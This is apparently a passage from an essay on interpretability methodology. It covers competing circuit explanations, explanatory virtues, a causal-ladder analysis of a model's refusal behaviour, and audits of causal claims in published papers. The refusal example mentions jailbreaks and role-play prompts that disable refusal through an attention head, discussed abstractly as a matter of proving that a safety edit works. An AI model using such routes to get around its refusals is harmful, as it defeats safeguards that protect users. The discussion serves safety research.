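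Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports conclusions about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that also fit the test results but fail in those conditions. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the type of input changed, and edited models that went back to their earlier behaviour when the prompt was paraphrased. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a method can look useful on a benchmark yet do just as well on a randomised network, so pragmatists also need comparison networks and error estimates.

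A pragmatist could test on more varied inputs, which doesn't require a causal graph. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They also concede that future work still has to show that their causal approach predicts failures in advance. The pragmatic approach is therefore strong where researchers can sample the conditions in which people will use the model. It is weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, because researchers can't sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

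### Different explanations for different purposes

Pluralists question the second premise, that there is one ideal description. A gas can be correctly described by its temperature and pressure or by the motion of its molecules, and neither description replaces the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this, accepting that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. Someone who wants only rough control of a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

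Pluralism explains why a circuit of attention heads and a circuit of learned features can both be right, but it does not reconcile two circuits of heads for the same behaviour that predict different effects from the same ablation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they like coherent stories and dislike ambiguity. That is a reason to distrust the expectation, but the conflicting circuits are still incompatible.

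*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sensibly allows researchers to choose the behaviour, the permitted explanations and the error measure to suit their purpose. Once those are chosen, the network and the task determine which explanations fit best. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, and their freedom to choose the criteria doesn't justify presenting one as *the* mechanism.

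### Simplicity and other virtues

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler or more general one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing this systematically in interpretability. Their motivating example is two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties they consider signs of truth, such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and unification (accounting for many observations together).

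Simplicity alone has at least three meanings in their framework: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, a sparse autoencoder could describe the earlier data, with three colours and three shapes, using six separate features or nine combined ones. The combined features are simpler if we count the features active on each input, but not if we count the features in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing sparsity with description length reduced unwanted splitting of features and gave a unique set of them. But that uniqueness depends on the chosen measure, and they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

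Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define this as being at a local maximum of

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. A small change to the explanation should therefore not improve the balance of accuracy and complexity. This guards against explanations with arbitrary extra parts, but a function can have many local maxima. On ordinary runs of the OR model, removing A from circuit {A} ruins its accuracy, adding B makes it more complex for no gain, and swapping A for B changes nothing. Circuit {A} is hard to vary in this sense, and by symmetry so is {B}.

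A researcher could use unification to choose between the two explanations, but might choose wrongly. If A also contributes to a second behaviour, a researcher who values shared components would prefer {A}, even though B still feeds the OR gate and forcing B to 1 still switches the output on. Explanatory virtues such as unification are reasonable grounds for giving one explanation a higher prior probability, but they shouldn't outweigh the result of an experiment that distinguishes between them.

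Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification and on appeal to general laws. They see more promise in compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter computation. Compact proofs avoid part of the uniqueness problem because two different explanations can each give a valid bound, but nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

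### Five claims about refusal

Whether a tie matters depends less on which philosophy a researcher holds than on what the researcher claims. Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called the causal ladder. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations $h$ go along with refusal $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? If so, one can predict refusal from those activations, but the model may not use them to refuse.
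- **Intervention:** does setting the activations change how often the model refuses, so that $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$? If so, the activations affect refusal on the tested prompts. They may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that got past the model's refusal, would a different activation have made it refuse? A yes applies to that run and not automatically to others.

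Evidence on one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher rung. Even evidence on the right rung can fit several explanations, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a model has a node D that is 1 when a request is dangerous and a node W that is 1 when its wording resembles requests the model learned to refuse. In the test set, D and W always agree. Four rules then fit the ordinary runs:

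| The model refuses when | Ordinary dangerous request | Same request with do(D=0) | Same request with do(W=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is 1 | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| W is 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| D or W is 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| D and W are both 1 | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Now suppose a researcher sets D to 0 on a dangerous request and the model complies. Two rules still fit the results, "D" and "D and W". The next table shows which claims the researcher can make without choosing between them.

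| Claim | Is the equivalence class enough? |
|---|---|
| The model will refuse familiar dangerous requests | Yes |
| Setting D to 0 will stop a refusal | Yes, because both surviving rules predict it |
| D was necessary for the refusal on this request | Yes, for the same reason |
| No route without D produces a refusal | Only if the list of rules covers every possible route |
| The model refuses whenever it detects danger | No, because only one surviving rule implies it |

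**Predicting outputs on familiar inputs** doesn't require a causal graph. All four rules gave the same answers before any intervention, so any of them is enough for a monitor as long as the inputs stay familiar. But safety teams care about dangerous requests in new wording (D=1, W=0), where one surviving rule predicts a refusal and the other predicts that the model will comply.

**Predicting the effect of one edit** requires the surviving rules to agree only about that edit. They agree about clearing D but disagree about clearing W, so the result of clearing D doesn't justify a prediction about clearing W. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses also tolerate different amounts of ambiguity in the nodes. A classifier for refusal can work with any reversible linear mixture of the right variables. Steering a model towards refusal may need only the subspace that holds the concept, whereas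 editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual variables. They leave open which of these levels is enough in practice.

The claim that a component is necessary is counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the claim names the prompt, the component and the replacement value, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with that value in place, using the same random seed if the model samples its output. The result still depends on the replacement value and on whether other components are allowed to respond. A claim such as "the model would have complied if it hadn't recognised the danger" is much harder to test, because the researcher must first know which activations represent recognising danger.

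A null result doesn't rule the component out as a cause. Under the rule "D or W", D is unnecessary on this request but still causes refusal on requests where W is 0.

**The claim that no other route produces the behaviour** is the hardest of the five to support with experiments on known components. Both surviving rules make D necessary for every refusal, but all four rules on the list were built only from D and W, so a third node that responds to requests in another language would be missing from all of them. The claim holds if every possible graph sends the behaviour through the same component, so it doesn't require a unique graph. Supporting it requires either a complete list of possible graphs or an argument from the architecture that no path can bypass the component.

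Whether the causal graph is unique matters most when a developer wants to block an effect. Suppose the developer finds that role-play prompts switch off refusal through a certain attention head, and disables the head's effect. Testing that edit can show that the attack no longer works on the prompts tried, but the claim that role-play can no longer switch off refusal is false if there is even one undiscovered route. If a thorough search finds no second route, the developer can make a narrower claim, which should include how the search was done.

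**Naming the algorithm** requires evidence that rules out every candidate but one, not counting trivial rewritings of it. In the example, a second experiment would settle which of the four rules is correct. If the model still refuses when W is 0, only the rule "D" remains. The researcher must also show that D stands for danger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and patching it into an input without the property makes the model treat the input as having it. The first condition concerns association, and the other two require interventions. Meeting all three is good evidence, although the subspace-patching illusion can still make the patching results misleading.

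### Auditing the claims in published papers

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the rung of the causal ladder that the evidence reached with the rung that verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" seem to imply. Roughly half of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues call these mismatches potential gaps, because researchers may use a verb out of convention without intending a considered causal claim.

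Lin and Liu asked whether papers state the assumptions that would make their causal claims identifiable. They call the common alternative "validation metric substitution", in which a paper offers a good score for faithfulness or interpretability as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions. In their first audit, one coder examined ten papers chosen to represent four kinds of method:

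- None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions.
- None had a test that counted as a full attempt to falsify an assumption, though three had a partial one.
- Five clearly substituted a validation score for an identification argument, and three did so in part. The other two were mainly critiques of existing methods.

The second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. This result provides almost no evidence that the papers lack them, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and few abstracts would mention such a section. The first audit's result of zero out of ten is better evidence because its coder searched the main texts, but ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is.

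The two coders also often disagreed. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement shows how unclear papers are about their assumptions, but it could equally come from an unclear coding scheme or from judging whole papers by their abstracts.

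The proposal doesn't depend much on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow it from econometrics, where authors normally explain why their data support a causal conclusion and readers argue about the stated assumptions. They want conferences to ask for five things:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy for identifying the cause.
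3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Some people object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that researchers can avoid the requirements by making only descriptive claims. This is fair for a paper that reports a correlation, but a developer who blocks a route and expects the behaviour to stop is relying on a causal claim, however the report is worded. Others object that formal disclosure is premature. Lin and Liu reply that researchers can use any causal framework and need only state the assumptions their experiments already rely on.

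The last objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell serious disclosures from empty ones, and they provide templates for each method. The risk remains because authors can meet the fourth requirement by describing a possible counterexample without ever looking for one. For claims about the only route to a dangerous behaviour, it would make sense to require authors to search for a counterexample.

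### The template applied to one circuit

Lin and Liu use the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues as their example and list three assumptions behind it. The table completes the template with results already described.

| Assumption | Evidence | How the claim should change |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route that matters | It stays within 0.46 of the full model's score, but some targeted removals make the two differ by up to 3.09 | "A circuit", not "the circuit" |
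| Interventions don't activate routes that are normally idle | Backup heads take over when the name movers are removed | Report effects in the intact and the damaged model separately |
| The logit difference captures the behaviour | It compares only the two names and ignores every other word | Claim a preference between names, not correct completion of the sentence |

Wang and colleagues engaged with the problem of parallel pathways by discovering the backup heads and devising the completeness test that exposed the larger gap, so Lin and Liu's statement that they never did is too harsh. But Wang and colleagues did not state the limits that these results place on their causal claim. With those limits included, the claim would be that 26 attention heads, with all MLP blocks running normally and the other heads held at their averages, recover 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name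 on sentences of the tested kind. That claim would remain true even if several other circuits fit the same description.
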